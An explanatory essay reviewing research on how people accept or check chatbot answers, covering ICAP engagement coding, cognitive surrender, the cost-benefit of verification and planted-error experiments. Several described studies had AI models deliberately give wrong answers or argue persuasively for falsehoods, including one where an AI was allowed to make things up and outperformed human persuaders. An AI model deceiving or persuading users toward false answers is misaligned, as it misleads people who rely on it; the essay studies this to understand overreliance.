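# Passive and active use of chat-based AI: why conversation does not by itself produce critical engagement

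## What counts as passive use, active use and critical engagement

A chatbot is a program that replies to messages in ordinary language and keeps track of the conversation. ChatGPT and its competitors run on large language models, systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent answers. People use them to look things up, draft documents, write code and get advice about health, money or the law. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer often reads as smoothly as a right one, so it matters a lot what the user does with the answer.

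Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer can type "why?" or "does that apply to me?" and get a response within seconds, whereas someone who doubts a sentence in an encyclopedia has to find another source. This ease could lead people to ask more questions and be more critical of a chatbot's answers than of a page of text. In research on learning, Chi and Wylie (2014) similarly argued in *The ICAP Framework* that students learn more from discussing material with a partner than from reading it, or even from explaining it to themselves.

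The expectation that people will engage critically because follow-up questions are easy to ask assumes a lot about the user. Users have to want to ask, which means suspecting that something might be off and thinking it worth another minute. They also have to know enough to ask a question that would expose a mistake, and have some way of judging the second reply other than the chatbot's own assurance. Readers of an encyclopedia need all of this too, and the chat window only makes asking easier.

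*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,222 people on the effect of the conversational format by itself. The researchers presented the same passages as a static encyclopedia entry, a chatbot reply typing itself out on screen, or a voice assistant's answer. Half of the passages contained errors or contradictions. People distinguished accurate passages from faulty ones better with static text than with the voice assistant. They also did better with static text than with the text chatbot, but that difference was statistically significant only in the second experiment.

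Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, gave 405 people two true and two false health texts, laid out as an article, a ChatGPT conversation or a forum post. People rated the true texts about equally credible in every layout. They rated the false texts 2.17 out of 5 on average as an article, 2.56 as a ChatGPT conversation and 2.83 as a forum post. The gap between true and false texts was 0.99 for the article and 0.53 for the ChatGPT conversation. The effect is not specific to AI, since false texts were rated most credible as forum posts, although the forum mock-up also included a username that hinted at medical expertise.

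Participants in both studies watched recordings, listened, or looked at still images, and none could ask a question, so the results do not refute the expectation. But they suggest that the appearance of a conversation, without the questioning, makes false statements slightly easier to believe. Any benefit must then come from what users type and do, and measuring that requires a way to classify it.

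### The ICAP scheme

Many researchers who study engagement with chatbots start from ICAP, which stands for interactive, constructive, active and passive. Chi and Wylie devised it for classrooms, and it classifies engagement by what a learner visibly does. In the passive mode, students take in material and do nothing else that an observer could see. In the active mode, they do something with the material, such as underlining a sentence or copying out a solution. In the constructive mode, they produce something that was not in the material, such as a prediction or an explanation in their own words. In the interactive mode, they do this in dialogue with a partner who does the same.

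Each mode includes the ones below it, and Chi and Wylie predicted that learning increases with each step up. They proposed that this happens because a passive learner stores new information in isolation, an active learner connects it to existing knowledge, a constructive learner infers something new, and partners in an interactive dialogue draw inferences from each other's inferences. They described these mental processes as hypothetical.

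*From Dialogue to Task* (Zhuang, Bakharia and colleagues, 2026) coded conversations between university students and AI helpers on a learning platform, and the students' messages show what the levels look like in a chat. "What is the correct answer?" is passive because it contains no content from the course. A student's question about what "1:N" meant in a particular database scenario is active because it is specific but includes no reasoning. In the constructive example, a student reasoned that a higher price would lead suppliers to supply more and asked whether that was right. In the interactive example, a student objected to the AI's proposed answer because a database rule did not fit a query that worked, and suggested flagging the question.

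Chi and Wylie use "interactive" much more strictly than people do in everyday speech. Both partners must contribute mainly new ideas, and they must take turns often. A computer can be one of the partners if it responds to the content. But a person who says "uh-huh" while the other explains is only in the active mode, and Chi and Wylie thought that the talker in such a lopsided dialogue may well learn more than the listener. In a chat with an AI, the talker is usually the AI. It produces new material at nearly every turn whatever the user types, so whether the chat is interactive depends almost entirely on what the user contributes, and twenty replies of "go on" are not enough.

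For the same reason, Zhuang and colleagues warn against inferring joint reasoning from the number of exchanges, and one experiment offers some support. In *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught people the same facts about recycling or public transport through an essay, a chatbot or a text game. In exploratory analyses of the chatbot and the game, how much people typed and how long they stayed were more closely related to how the session felt to them than to what they learned.

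Researchers have adapted ICAP differently, which affects the percentages they report. *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the interactive level when coding single messages, because every message in a chatbot log already belongs to an exchange. *The Agency Gap in AI-Supported Writing* (2025) keeps that level for messages that build on or challenge the AI's reasoning. Chi and Wylie include asking a question among constructive behaviours, whereas Zhuang and colleagues count a specific question without reasoning as active.

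The choice of which conversations to count matters even more. Zhuang and colleagues excluded 1,894 of their 2,723 conversations because the students had only pressed buttons that sent ready-made messages, which counts as passive under the coding rules. Of the remaining 829, 37% were passive. Including the excluded conversations would have raised the figure to 81%.

A deeper limitation is that Chi and Wylie built ICAP to predict learning. Spotting a false answer is different and needs its own terms. Passive use means accepting a chatbot's output with no visible effort to question, test, compare or rework it. Active use means doing something with the output, such as following up, applying it or changing it, whether or not the user checks if it is true. Critical engagement means judging whether the output is right and fit for the purpose, on grounds the user could state. Constructive engagement,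 roughly as in ICAP, means adding one's own reasoning by elaborating, testing, revising or extending ideas.

The sociologist Mark Carrigan considers the contrast between active and passive too binary. In *What does it mean for students to use AI*, he offers a provisional, more demanding idea of active use, in which students feel that they are learning and working with knowledge, their understanding changes, and they keep the relevant ability even though they used the AI. This is a reasonable goal for a university, but it is hard to apply to a chat log, which doesn't show what students felt or whether they kept the ability.

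### One lease clause, four tenants

Suppose a tenant wants to move out eight months early, but a clause in her lease makes her liable for rent until the end of the term. She pastes the clause into a chatbot and asks whether she really has to pay. The chatbot replies, correctly for where she lives, that the landlord has a legal duty to look for a replacement and that she owes rent only until a new tenant moves in. Here are four people in that position.

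Ruth reads the reply, is relieved, and gives notice. This is passive use.

Omar asks ten more questions. He asks how much notice to give, has the chatbot draft a letter and then make it friendlier, asks about his deposit, and works out his own plan for finding a replacement tenant. Throughout, he takes the first reply for granted. His use is active, and the plan may even count as constructive, but he never checks whether the landlord has the duty that everything else depends on.

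Ingrid asks her one question, closes the chat and looks up the statute. She finds the relevant section and reads it against her lease.

Pete also asks once and types "thanks". He went through the same thing two years ago and remembers how a housing adviser explained the rule. He considers whether this clause differs from the old one, decides that it does not, and accepts the reply for reasons he could explain. Ingrid and Pete have both engaged critically, although Pete did not reject or change a word. Lee and Yu (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, likewise found that students who accept a suggestion are not necessarily being uncritical.

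The transcripts of Ruth, Ingrid and Pete are practically identical, and only Omar's looks engaged. A transcript records requests for reasons, objections, corrections, new constraints and test results that the user brings back. It omits a statute open in another window, a phone call to a friend, a silent comparison with past experience, and what the person finally did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge similar gaps in their own logs, which lack the users' prior knowledge, their goals outside the conversation and anything they learned later. Chi and Wylie made a similar concession about classrooms, where a student who seems only to be underlining may be thinking hard.

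In *RelianceScope*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded what students did in their code editor as well as in the chat while building a small web application with a chatbot's help. The researchers coded how a student asked for help separately from how the student used the reply, and found that the two were only weakly related (Somers' D, a correlation-like measure, was 0.09 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). Some students asked a precise question and then pasted the answer in unread or simply moved on. Each such episode went with a score about 0.6 points lower on a ten-question test afterwards, while each episode of asking vaguely and then adapting the reply or writing one's own code went with a score about 0.4 points higher. These are correlations, and the other seven combinations showed no clear relationship with the score, so the exact sizes deserve little weight. It is clearer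 that a good question in the log is poor evidence of careful use. Jin and colleagues also had to exclude eleven chat logs because the students had copied code from an outside source, presumably another chatbot. Judged by the course chatbot's log alone, those students could have seemed to be working independently.

Suppose the chatbot in the lease example is wrong, and the law where the tenants live imposes no such duty on the landlord. Ruth and Omar now stand to owe eight months' rent, so Ruth's correct decision in the original example was luck. Ingrid finds out in time. Pete's outcome depends on what he remembers. If his earlier tenancy was in another state with a different rule, he accepts a false answer, though he can give a reason for it. Critical engagement makes a correct decision more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

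### Measuring whether people follow an answer

Researchers need to record what people do with both right and wrong AI answers. The follow rate is the share of consulted answers that a user adopts. To override an answer is to reject it after seeing it. Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong. Calibrated reliance means following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

A single overall follow rate cannot distinguish these. If a share *p* of the answers is right, then

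overall follow rate = *p* × (follow rate for right answers) + (1 − *p*) × (follow rate for wrong answers).

If a chatbot is right 80% of the time, a user who adopts 80% of its answers regardless of whether they are right has the same overall follow rate as a user who adopts every right answer and no wrong one. Only the second user is distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Overriding the chatbot more often is no improvement if the user rejects right answers as readily as wrong ones.

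Jin and colleagues note that education researchers also use "over-reliance" for learners who give up control of their own learning. A student who pastes in code she does not understand over-relies in this sense even if the code is correct. "Cognitive offloading", which means handing part of a mental task to an outside aid, is a clearer term for her case. Offloading can be sensible, as when Ingrid let the chatbot translate the legal language but did the checking herself. Cognitive surrender, as Shaw and Nave call it, goes further, because the user adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning independently.

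A scaffold is a prompt, rule, interface feature or lesson that supports the user's thinking without doing it for them. If the chatbot had asked the tenant which state she lives in and told her what to look for in that state's housing statute, that would have been a scaffold. A finished letter to the landlord would not count as one, because it would do the thinking for her.

A researcher can only tell Pete from Ruth by asking for their reasons, or by deliberately having the AI give a wrong answer and seeing who notices. Other study designs are suited to other questions, and each misses something different.

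| Kind of study | What it can measure | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with planted errors | Follow rates for right and wrong answers, and so overreliance | Whether people would check in daily life, when the stakes and the topic are their own |
| Surveys and interviews | Reasons, habits and checks outside the chat, as people report them | The distance between what people report and what they do |
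| Conversation records | Follow-ups, objections and reworking inside the chat | Silent judgement, outside checks, final decisions |
| Experiments on scaffolds | Whether a change to the chatbot or the task changes behaviour | Whether the change lasts once the scaffold is gone |
| Unaided tests, taken later without the AI | What the user has kept | Whether the user examined the answers at the time |
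| Trials in courses and workplaces | Behaviour and results on real tasks | Which part of a new routine made the difference |

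## Why people accept answers in a conversation: the theories

In the lease example, Ruth and Omar both relied on the chatbot's first reply without asking whether it was true. They may have stopped reasoning once they had an answer, seen nothing suspicious in the reply, not known what to ask, or decided that checking was not worth the trouble. Each explanation corresponds to a different theory, and the theories suggest different remedies.

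### Is AI a third system of thought?

Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate and tiring thinking, which Daniel Kahneman popularised as System 1 and System 2. In a common version of this dual-process theory, people rely on intuition and deliberate only when they notice a conflict or feel unsure. For example, a diner glances at a restaurant bill and pays it, but if the total looks too high, she adds up the items first. On this view, people accept a chatbot's answer when nothing about it looks wrong.

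Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, object that dual-process theories assume all thinking happens inside the thinker's head. Their Tri-System Theory adds a System 3, reasoning done by an AI, which a person can consult before, during or instead of their own thinking. They describe several routes from a question to an answer. In offloading, the person keeps reasoning and incorporates what the AI provides. In surrender, the person thinks only briefly before adopting the AI's answer. On the "autopilot" route, the person adopts the answer without thinking first. Other routes are mixed, such as checking an answer and then adopting it.

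Shaw and Nave also distinguish surrender from automation bias, an older term from research on automated aids. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two kinds of error that automation bias produces: people follow incorrect advice (errors of commission) or miss a problem because the aid did not flag it (errors of omission). Surrender is broader because it describes how someone arrived at an answer, even a correct one. Ruth surrendered even in the original example, where no error occurred.

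*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students' work on mathematics problems, argues that the new category explains more than the old ones. Calculators, spreadsheets and search engines made people much more efficient without the loss of retained knowledge that the study reports for generative AI. A student with a calculator still has to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can make that decision too. This difference is important, but offloading could also account for it if people are handing over a larger part of the task than they used to.

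The case for a new *system* is weaker. In Shaw and Nave's own description of surrender, the person does a little System 1 thinking before consulting the AI and perhaps a little more afterwards. Dual-process theory already predicts this behavior when a plausible answer is at hand and nothing seems wrong, even though the source of the answer is new.

The original two systems are also controversial. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recounts Keren and Schul's criticism that speed, effort and consciousness do not reliably go together, so a process can be fast but deliberate, or slow but automatic. Researchers have also extended the numbering in different ways. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva and his team use "System 0" for AI as an extension of human thought, while the computer scientist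 Neil Lawrence had earlier used "System Zero" for AI that manipulates people's instincts. This suggests that the numbers are labels for ways of using AI, and that we can learn little from them about how the mind works.

Shaw and Nave's experiments also have a measurement problem. When participants consulted the AI and it was wrong, the researchers counted following it as surrender, and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading. But someone who tried to solve the puzzle, failed and decided that the AI was more likely to be right would count as having surrendered, despite having deliberated. Someone who solved the puzzle alone and ignored the AI's suggestion would count as having offloaded, even though the AI contributed nothing. Following the AI was not obviously foolish either. In the first experiment, people without AI solved 46% of the puzzles, so a person who always followed an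 AI that was right about half the time would have done no worse on average than they did.

Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system with a better record can be the best policy. "Cognitive surrender" is therefore a useful name for a way of accepting answers. Researchers would need evidence about what reasoning, if any, people did to show that it also explains why they accept them.

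### Fluent answers and missing signs of doubt

If people deliberate only when something seems off, they need some sign that an answer might be wrong. A friend who does not really know the law on leases tends to hesitate, say "I think", or lose her thread. A chatbot can produce a well-organised paragraph whether or not it has the facts right, so its users lose these warning signs, which work fairly well with people.

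Shaw and Nave argue that fluency is central to surrender. They propose that people treat smooth, confident output as authoritative, which weakens the uncertainty that would otherwise prompt them to deliberate. In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about product design. They think companies' pursuit of "zero-friction" interfaces leads people to feel too early that a question is settled.

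The fluency account explains why an intelligent person with plenty of time might accept a wrong answer, since they see no reason to use that time to check it. It could also explain why explanations sometimes backfire. Communications of the ACM cites a 2021 study in which adding explanations to an AI's answers made people more likely to accept the answers, right or wrong. Riva interprets this to mean that an explanation creates an illusion of understanding, which people process intuitively instead of examining the argument.

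Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, provide evidence that an available answer changes how unsure people feel. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to respond. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. Access to this advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses, and it made little difference whether participants requested the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. Participants with access to the advice were right about a third as often as those without it, but nearly twice as confident.

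This would be expected if a ready answer removes the feeling of not knowing. But the participants had little reason to suspect that the researchers had picked questions on which the AI would fail. If they expected it to be right about most things, it made sense for them to answer more often and with more confidence. The experiments also compare having advice with not having it, rather than a smooth answer with a hesitant one. The layout experiments by Anderl and colleagues do not settle this either, since they varied the format of the answers but not the prose.

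### The assistant finishes the task and the user has to object

A third explanation is that the user usually has to be the one to ask for evidence, propose an alternative or point out that the question was badly framed. By default, a chatbot attempts the task it receives. Someone who asks whether she owes rent gets an answer, and the exchange can end there, with the task apparently complete.

A human adviser often does some of this work. A housing adviser asked about the lease would probably start by asking where the tenant lives, because the rule varies from place to place. Omar asked the chatbot several questions, but never whether the rule applied in his state. He may have been willing to check, but he couldn't have known to ask without knowing that the law varies, which was part of what he needed the chatbot to tell him. His mistake resembles an error of omission, since nothing in the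 reply alerted him to the problem.

Using a chatbot therefore shifts the user's work from producing an answer to checking one. Communications of the ACM describes this shift among programmers, who used to choose an algorithm and write the code. With AI assistants, they concentrate on finding and fixing mistakes in the output, much as a manager would. Checking work is difficult for someone who has never done it. A beginner can ask a chatbot to write a program long before they can tell whether the program is safe to run.

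Designers could change the default. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) argues that AI agents should recognise requests that seem harmless but are ambiguous in context, and should then challenge the person or ask for human verification. If the division of labour is a large part of the problem, an assistant would help Omar more by asking which state he lives in than by urging him to think critically, because a general warning would still leave him to work out what to be critical about.

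This explanation overlaps with the fluency account, because a finished letter looks more settled than a list of open questions. But the two make different predictions about a user who is already suspicious. Suspicion should be enough to make the user start checking if fluency is the cause. If the cause is the division of labour, a suspicious beginner may type "are you sure?", get a confident "yes", and still not know whether the answer is right.

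### When checking is not worth the cost

The explanations so far treat unchecked acceptance as a failure of some kind. It can also be a reasonable way to save time. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a classic view on which people delegate to a machine when they trust it more than they trust themselves, and notes that relying more on an AI that one judges to be more accurate is rational. The same reasoning applies to checking. A user should check an answer when

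(chance of error) × (chance the check finds it) × (loss avoided) > cost of checking.

Suppose that checking an answer takes 5 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and that the damage from acting on a wrong answer takes 40 minutes to repair. If 5% of answers are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 40 = 1.6 minutes of repairs, which is less than the 5 minutes it takes. If 25% are wrong, it saves 8 minutes. Checking saves time overall when more than about 16% of answers are wrong.

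Under this rule, a better model can leave more errors in a user's work. If the model is wrong 25% of the time, a rational user checks every answer and catches four errors in five, so 5% of the answers she uses are wrong. If the model improves and is wrong only 15% of the time, a check takes 5 minutes but saves her only 4.8 on average, so she stops checking. Then 15% of the answers she uses are wrong, three times as many as before. She still gains, because her average time per answer falls from 7 minutes (5 for the check and 2 for repairs) to 6. But a client who relies on her work and doesn't care how long it took is worse off. The share of errors in her work returns to its old level only when the model's error rate falls to 5%.

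Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, analyse this conflict of interest mathematically. In their model, a worker chooses whether to delegate a task to an AI and how much effort *s* to spend on verifying the result. The net benefit of verifying is

(1 − *p*ₐ) × [(*b* + *ℓ*) × *p*w − *C*w] × *φ*(*s*) − *C*v(*s*).

Here 1 − *p*ₐ is the chance that the AI is wrong, and *φ*(*s*) is the chance that the worker's effort reveals the error. The expression in square brackets is what she gains from finding the error. Succeeding instead of failing is worth *b* + *ℓ* to her, but if she redoes the task she succeeds only with probability *p*w, and redoing it costs *C*w. The last term, *C*v(*s*), is the cost of verifying. This extends the simple rule by letting the worker choose how thoroughly to check and by allowing for errors that she finds but can't fix.

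Huang and colleagues prove that AI can make a worker less valuable to an employer even when she is fully rational and better off with the AI herself. This happens when she is poor at spotting errors and the employer has more to lose from them than she does. In their worked example, a more capable AI worsens the output of a wider range of workers who are poor at spotting errors, because more of them delegate without checking. Workers who overestimate the AI's accuracy delegate too much even by their own standards.

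The chance of finding an error can be much lower than 80%. To illustrate how to apply their model, Huang and colleagues used data on one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases alone and with a diagnostic AI's output. The clinician's diagnosis fully matched the experts' in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with the AI. The AI's own diagnosis matched in 36.8%. Using the AI saved about a third of the time, but on the model's assumptions, the clinician detected only about 9% of its errors. One person's results cannot establish how well clinicians check, but they show how much the value of checking depends on the detection rate. At 9%, the 5-minute check in the example above would save less than a minute even if a quarter of the answers were wrong. Such a user needs a better way of checking, because checking more diligently in the same way would mostly waste time.

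### Rare errors and uneven models

As errors become rarer, fewer answers are worth checking, but the exceptions can be very important. If 1% of answers are wrong, the 5-minute check is worthwhile only when it could prevent a loss of more than 625 minutes, or about ten hours. A bad restaurant suggestion is unlikely to waste that much time. But suppose Ruth's rent is $1,500 a month and a mistake about the lease could cost her $12,000. With a 1% chance of error and an 80% chance that the check finds it, the check would be worth 0.01 × 0.8 × $12,000 = $96 to her, if finding the mistake would save her the whole sum. Skipping it was rational delegation only if she thought an error was extremely unlikely or had no useful way to check.

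Someone who asks three questions a day and gets a wrong answer 1% of the time receives about one wrong answer a month, and may not notice it. After months of asking for restaurant suggestions and recipes, a person can come to believe that checking is pointless, and may then not check an answer about a lease.

Users also need to know how likely an error is, and this differs a great deal between models. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (October 2026), a test from the AI evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, measures factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and business. It reports accuracy separately from a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially or not at all.

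The most accurate model on the test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, is 67, so it must get about 12% wrong, more than half of the questions it fails to answer correctly. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, share the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so knowing a lot is evidently a different ability from admitting ignorance.

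Suppose two models both answer 79% of the questions correctly, but one has Fable's tendency to guess and the other has a hallucination rate of 4%. The first model's full answers are wrong about 13% of the time, and the second's about 1%. If a wrong answer wastes an hour, the 5-minute check saves an average of 6.3 minutes with the first model and half a minute with the second. A user who trusts all AI models equally will check the second model too much or the first too little. These percentages should not guide everyday use, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy for the models, and ordinary requests are probably easier.

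Experience with one model may not carry over to its successor either. The Decoder reported that on an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 50%, compared with 4% for the two Gemini 4 models on the current version. The questions have changed, so the rates can't be compared exactly, but a Gemini user who had learned to expect a guess would probably need to revise that expectation.

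### Telling the explanations apart

All four explanations predict that people will often follow wrong answers, so a high follow rate does not favour any of them. All four can also be true at once. A fluent answer may lead a user to underestimate the chance of error, and a user who doesn't know what to ask is unlikely to find an error. Either user might sensibly weigh the effort of checking against its likely benefit and still skip a check she needed.

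Experiments can separate these theories by changing one thing at a time. To test fluency, researchers could tell people that style is unrelated to accuracy, then show them the same answer in smooth and halting prose. A rational user should then ignore the style. If people still check the halting version more often, ease of reading affects their scrutiny directly.

Rational delegation predicts that people will check more when errors are more common or have worse consequences, and less when checking takes longer. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance when verifying the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the task alone. Rational delegation predicts this too, because such explanations make checking easier. The fluency account alone doesn't explain why the relative effort of checking should matter. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people sought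 and followed the AI's advice less when they were rewarded for accuracy and penalized for mistakes, which also suggests that they weigh consequences. But they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI, so incentives did not remove the whole effect.

If the division of labour is the main obstacle, paying beginners to be careful should help them only a little, because they still would not know what to look for. They should improve much more if the assistant names the fact its answer depends on, such as the state whose law applies. Experts should benefit less from this, since they would have thought of that fact themselves.

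Surrender is the hardest to isolate because it is distinguished by an absence of deliberation. Shaw and Nave expected feedback about wrong answers to weaken deference if people were mainly responding to how accurate the AI seemed. When they combined this feedback with payment for correct answers, participants rejected wrong answers about twice as often but still followed most of them. Because participants received both, they could have improved because they cared more about being right or because they had learned that the AI was unreliable. The cost-benefit rule predicts an improvement in either case. A more direct test would be to ask people why they accepted an answer. A rational delegator should be able to say that she relied on the AI and why that seemed reasonable. Someone who surrendered should have little to offer beyond the AI's explanation, and might remember its reasoning as her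 own.

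## Experiments with planted errors: how often people follow a wrong answer

When someone accepts a wrong answer from a chatbot in daily life, usually nobody notices, so researchers plant errors and count how many people accept them.

### Seven puzzles and a chatbot that is wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments of this kind, with 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a wrong answer that comes easily to mind. In a similar puzzle, a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. How much does the pen cost? It costs 10 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 20 cents, which would make the notebook $2.20 and the total $2.40.

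In the first experiment, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles in a laboratory. One group of 121 worked alone. The other 238 had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o next to each puzzle, and could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the model give the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and the obvious but wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation either way.

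People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. They therefore adopted a wrong answer from the chat on about 42% of all the puzzles with a planted error (0.528 × 0.798).

People without AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with the chat window solved 71.0% when the AI was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These figures fit together if people who left the chat closed did as well as people who had no AI. On puzzles where the AI was right, the expected accuracy is then

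0.544 × 0.927 + 0.456 × 0.458 ≈ 71%.

On puzzles where it was wrong, the expected accuracy is

0.528 × 0.202 + 0.472 × 0.458 ≈ 32%,

if everyone who rejected the AI's answer went on to find the right one. Both results are within a percentage point of what happened. This suggests that the people who asked the chatbot were about as good at the puzzles as those who didn't, which will be useful below.

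Access to the AI also made people more confident. They rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those who worked alone. People who happened to get more of the sabotaged puzzles were not significantly less confident than those who got fewer.

People who trusted AI more used the chatbot more and were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them. People who enjoy effortful thinking asked the chatbot less often. Once they had asked, though, they were not reliably better at rejecting a wrong answer in this experiment, so their advantage may have come mostly from asking less often.

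### Agreeing with the AI and being swayed by it

The planted errors were the same mistakes that people tend to make without help, so a follow rate of 80% does not show that the chatbot misled four out of five people. Someone who already thinks that the pen costs 20 cents and then reads "20 cents" in the chat has agreed with the AI without being influenced by it, except perhaps by losing a last chance to reconsider.

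Compared with the group without AI, planted errors lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, from 45.8% to 31.5%. If the chatbot affected only the people who opened the chat, the whole drop comes from 52.8% of the attempts, and accuracy on those attempts fell by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). So when 100 people consult the AI and get a wrong answer, about 80 adopt it, but only about 27 more end up wrong than would have without the AI.

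This is much less than 80, but still a lot. A wrong answer can only mislead people who would otherwise have been right, which is about 46 in 100. Losing 27 of them means that about 59% were misled. Right answers produced a gain of 46 among the 54 in 100 who would otherwise have been wrong, so the AI corrected about 85% of them. By this measure, people distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than the raw follow rates suggest (85% against 59%, instead of 93% against 80%).

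A more direct method is to ask people for their own answer first and see whether they change it. Jones, Wong and colleagues did this in four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each and answered those five again.

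In the third experiment, with 420 students, the last of the five questions was always one that the student had already answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average). The AI argued for the wrong answer, and 42% of the students who talked with it switched to that answer. Among students who could not talk to the AI and only saw a message saying that the wrong answer was correct, 17% switched. Jones and colleagues would have expected about 3% to switch by chance at that level of confidence.

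We know the AI swayed these students because they had been right a few minutes earlier. But the researchers had told it to be as persuasive as it could and allowed it to make things up. Ordinary chatbots don't try to persuade people of an assigned falsehood, so 42% is not an estimate of how often people abandon a right answer in normal use.

The comparison between talking and reading is more informative, and partly favours conversation. On the earlier questions in the same experiment, among students who never learned whether they had been right, talking to the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. The one-line message persuaded 25% when the AI was right and 32% when it was wrong. Conversation made students more likely to accept the AI's answer in both cases, but it also helped them tell which answers to accept, presumably because a true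 answer is easier to defend against questions than a false one.

Jones and colleagues did not plan this comparison in advance. The benefit also seems to depend on what the user already knows. In their first two experiments, each student's last discussion was about a question they felt unsure of, with average confidence of just over 20%. In these discussions, the AI was as persuasive when it argued for a falsehood as when it argued for the truth. Questions that people feel unsure about are also the ones they are most likely to bring to a chatbot. Longer discussions did not offer much protection either. The number of messages was slightly related to resisting the AI in the second experiment and unrelated to it in the third.

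The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human persuaders, who got the same instructions. When arguing for a false answer in the last discussion, GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time and the humans 33%. Humans did worst, at 26%, when they argued for a false answer they had rejected at the start. People may be bad at defending what they don't believe, or their doubts may show. A chatbot's prose shows less sign of doubt, which fits the idea that its users lack the usual warning signs. But the evidence for a difference is inconclusive, because the gap in success rates between true and false answers was not significantly larger for humans than for the AI.

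### When people could say "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people ended up right or wrong, but a careful person who can't tell may prefer not to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues measured whether people chose not to answer, using six questions about details in films, such as which pet Asenath has in *Joseph: King of Dreams*. The advice came from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that almost always got these questions wrong. In the first experiment, participants could query it live. In the other four, they saw one of three answers the researchers had recorded from it.

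In the first experiment, 36% of responses without AI were "I don't know" or something equivalent, compared with 6% with AI. In a repetition with recorded answers, the share fell from 44% to 3%. The fourth experiment, with 843 people, shows what people answered instead. Half of the participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", and they saw a reminder of this with every question. The share of wrong answers in the table is 100% minus the other two shares.

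| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 31.7% | 27.8% | 40.5% |
| AI, no payment | 1.7% | 10.5% | 87.8% |
| No AI, payment | 40.7% | 26.9% | 32.4% |
| AI, payment | 7.8% | 16.0% | 76.2% |

Without payment, access to the AI more than doubled the share of wrong answers. Nearly two thirds of the additional wrong answers replaced "I don't know", and the rest replaced right answers.

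Asenath's pet is a cat, and the recorded answers were a monkey, a falcon and a dove. Few people would have come up with the same wrong animal on their own, so mere agreement is a less plausible explanation here than with the puzzles.

The 10.5% of right answers in the second row are also doubtful evidence of independent judgment. According to the researchers' answer key, two of the 18 recorded answers were acceptable: that the turtle in *Momo* is green, and that the team in *Bend It Like Beckham* wears white. Someone who copied every suggestion would therefore have scored about 11% on average.

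In the third experiment, participants also rated their confidence after each question. Without payment, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. With payment, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. Payment made participants without AI somewhat more confident but did not significantly change the confidence of those with it.

Participants in these experiments had to click to see the advice, and did so for an average of about five of the six questions. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, much as AI summaries do in a search engine. Participants answered "I don't know" 34.5% of the time without the advice and 1.2% of the time with it. So the effect does not depend on people choosing to ask an AI, which might have committed them to using the reply.

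The main limitation is that Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions because the model failed on them. In July 2026 they also put the questions to three newer models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three got the pet, the team's colours and a character's hairstyle right, but failed to identify the vehicle that the heroine of an Italian comedy drives. A person using one of these models who never said "I don't know" would have done well on most of the questions. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as much when the advice is usually right. If they do, it may often be for the better, because the advice will have given them the answer.

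### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave about half of 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. These participants followed 72.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 74.6% for those without a time limit. The limit did more harm to people who rejected the AI's answer, because they had little time to find the right one. Across all three experiments, people under time pressure rejected the wrong answer and got the puzzle right in only 6.2% of the consultations where the AI was wrong, about 12 percentage points less than without it.

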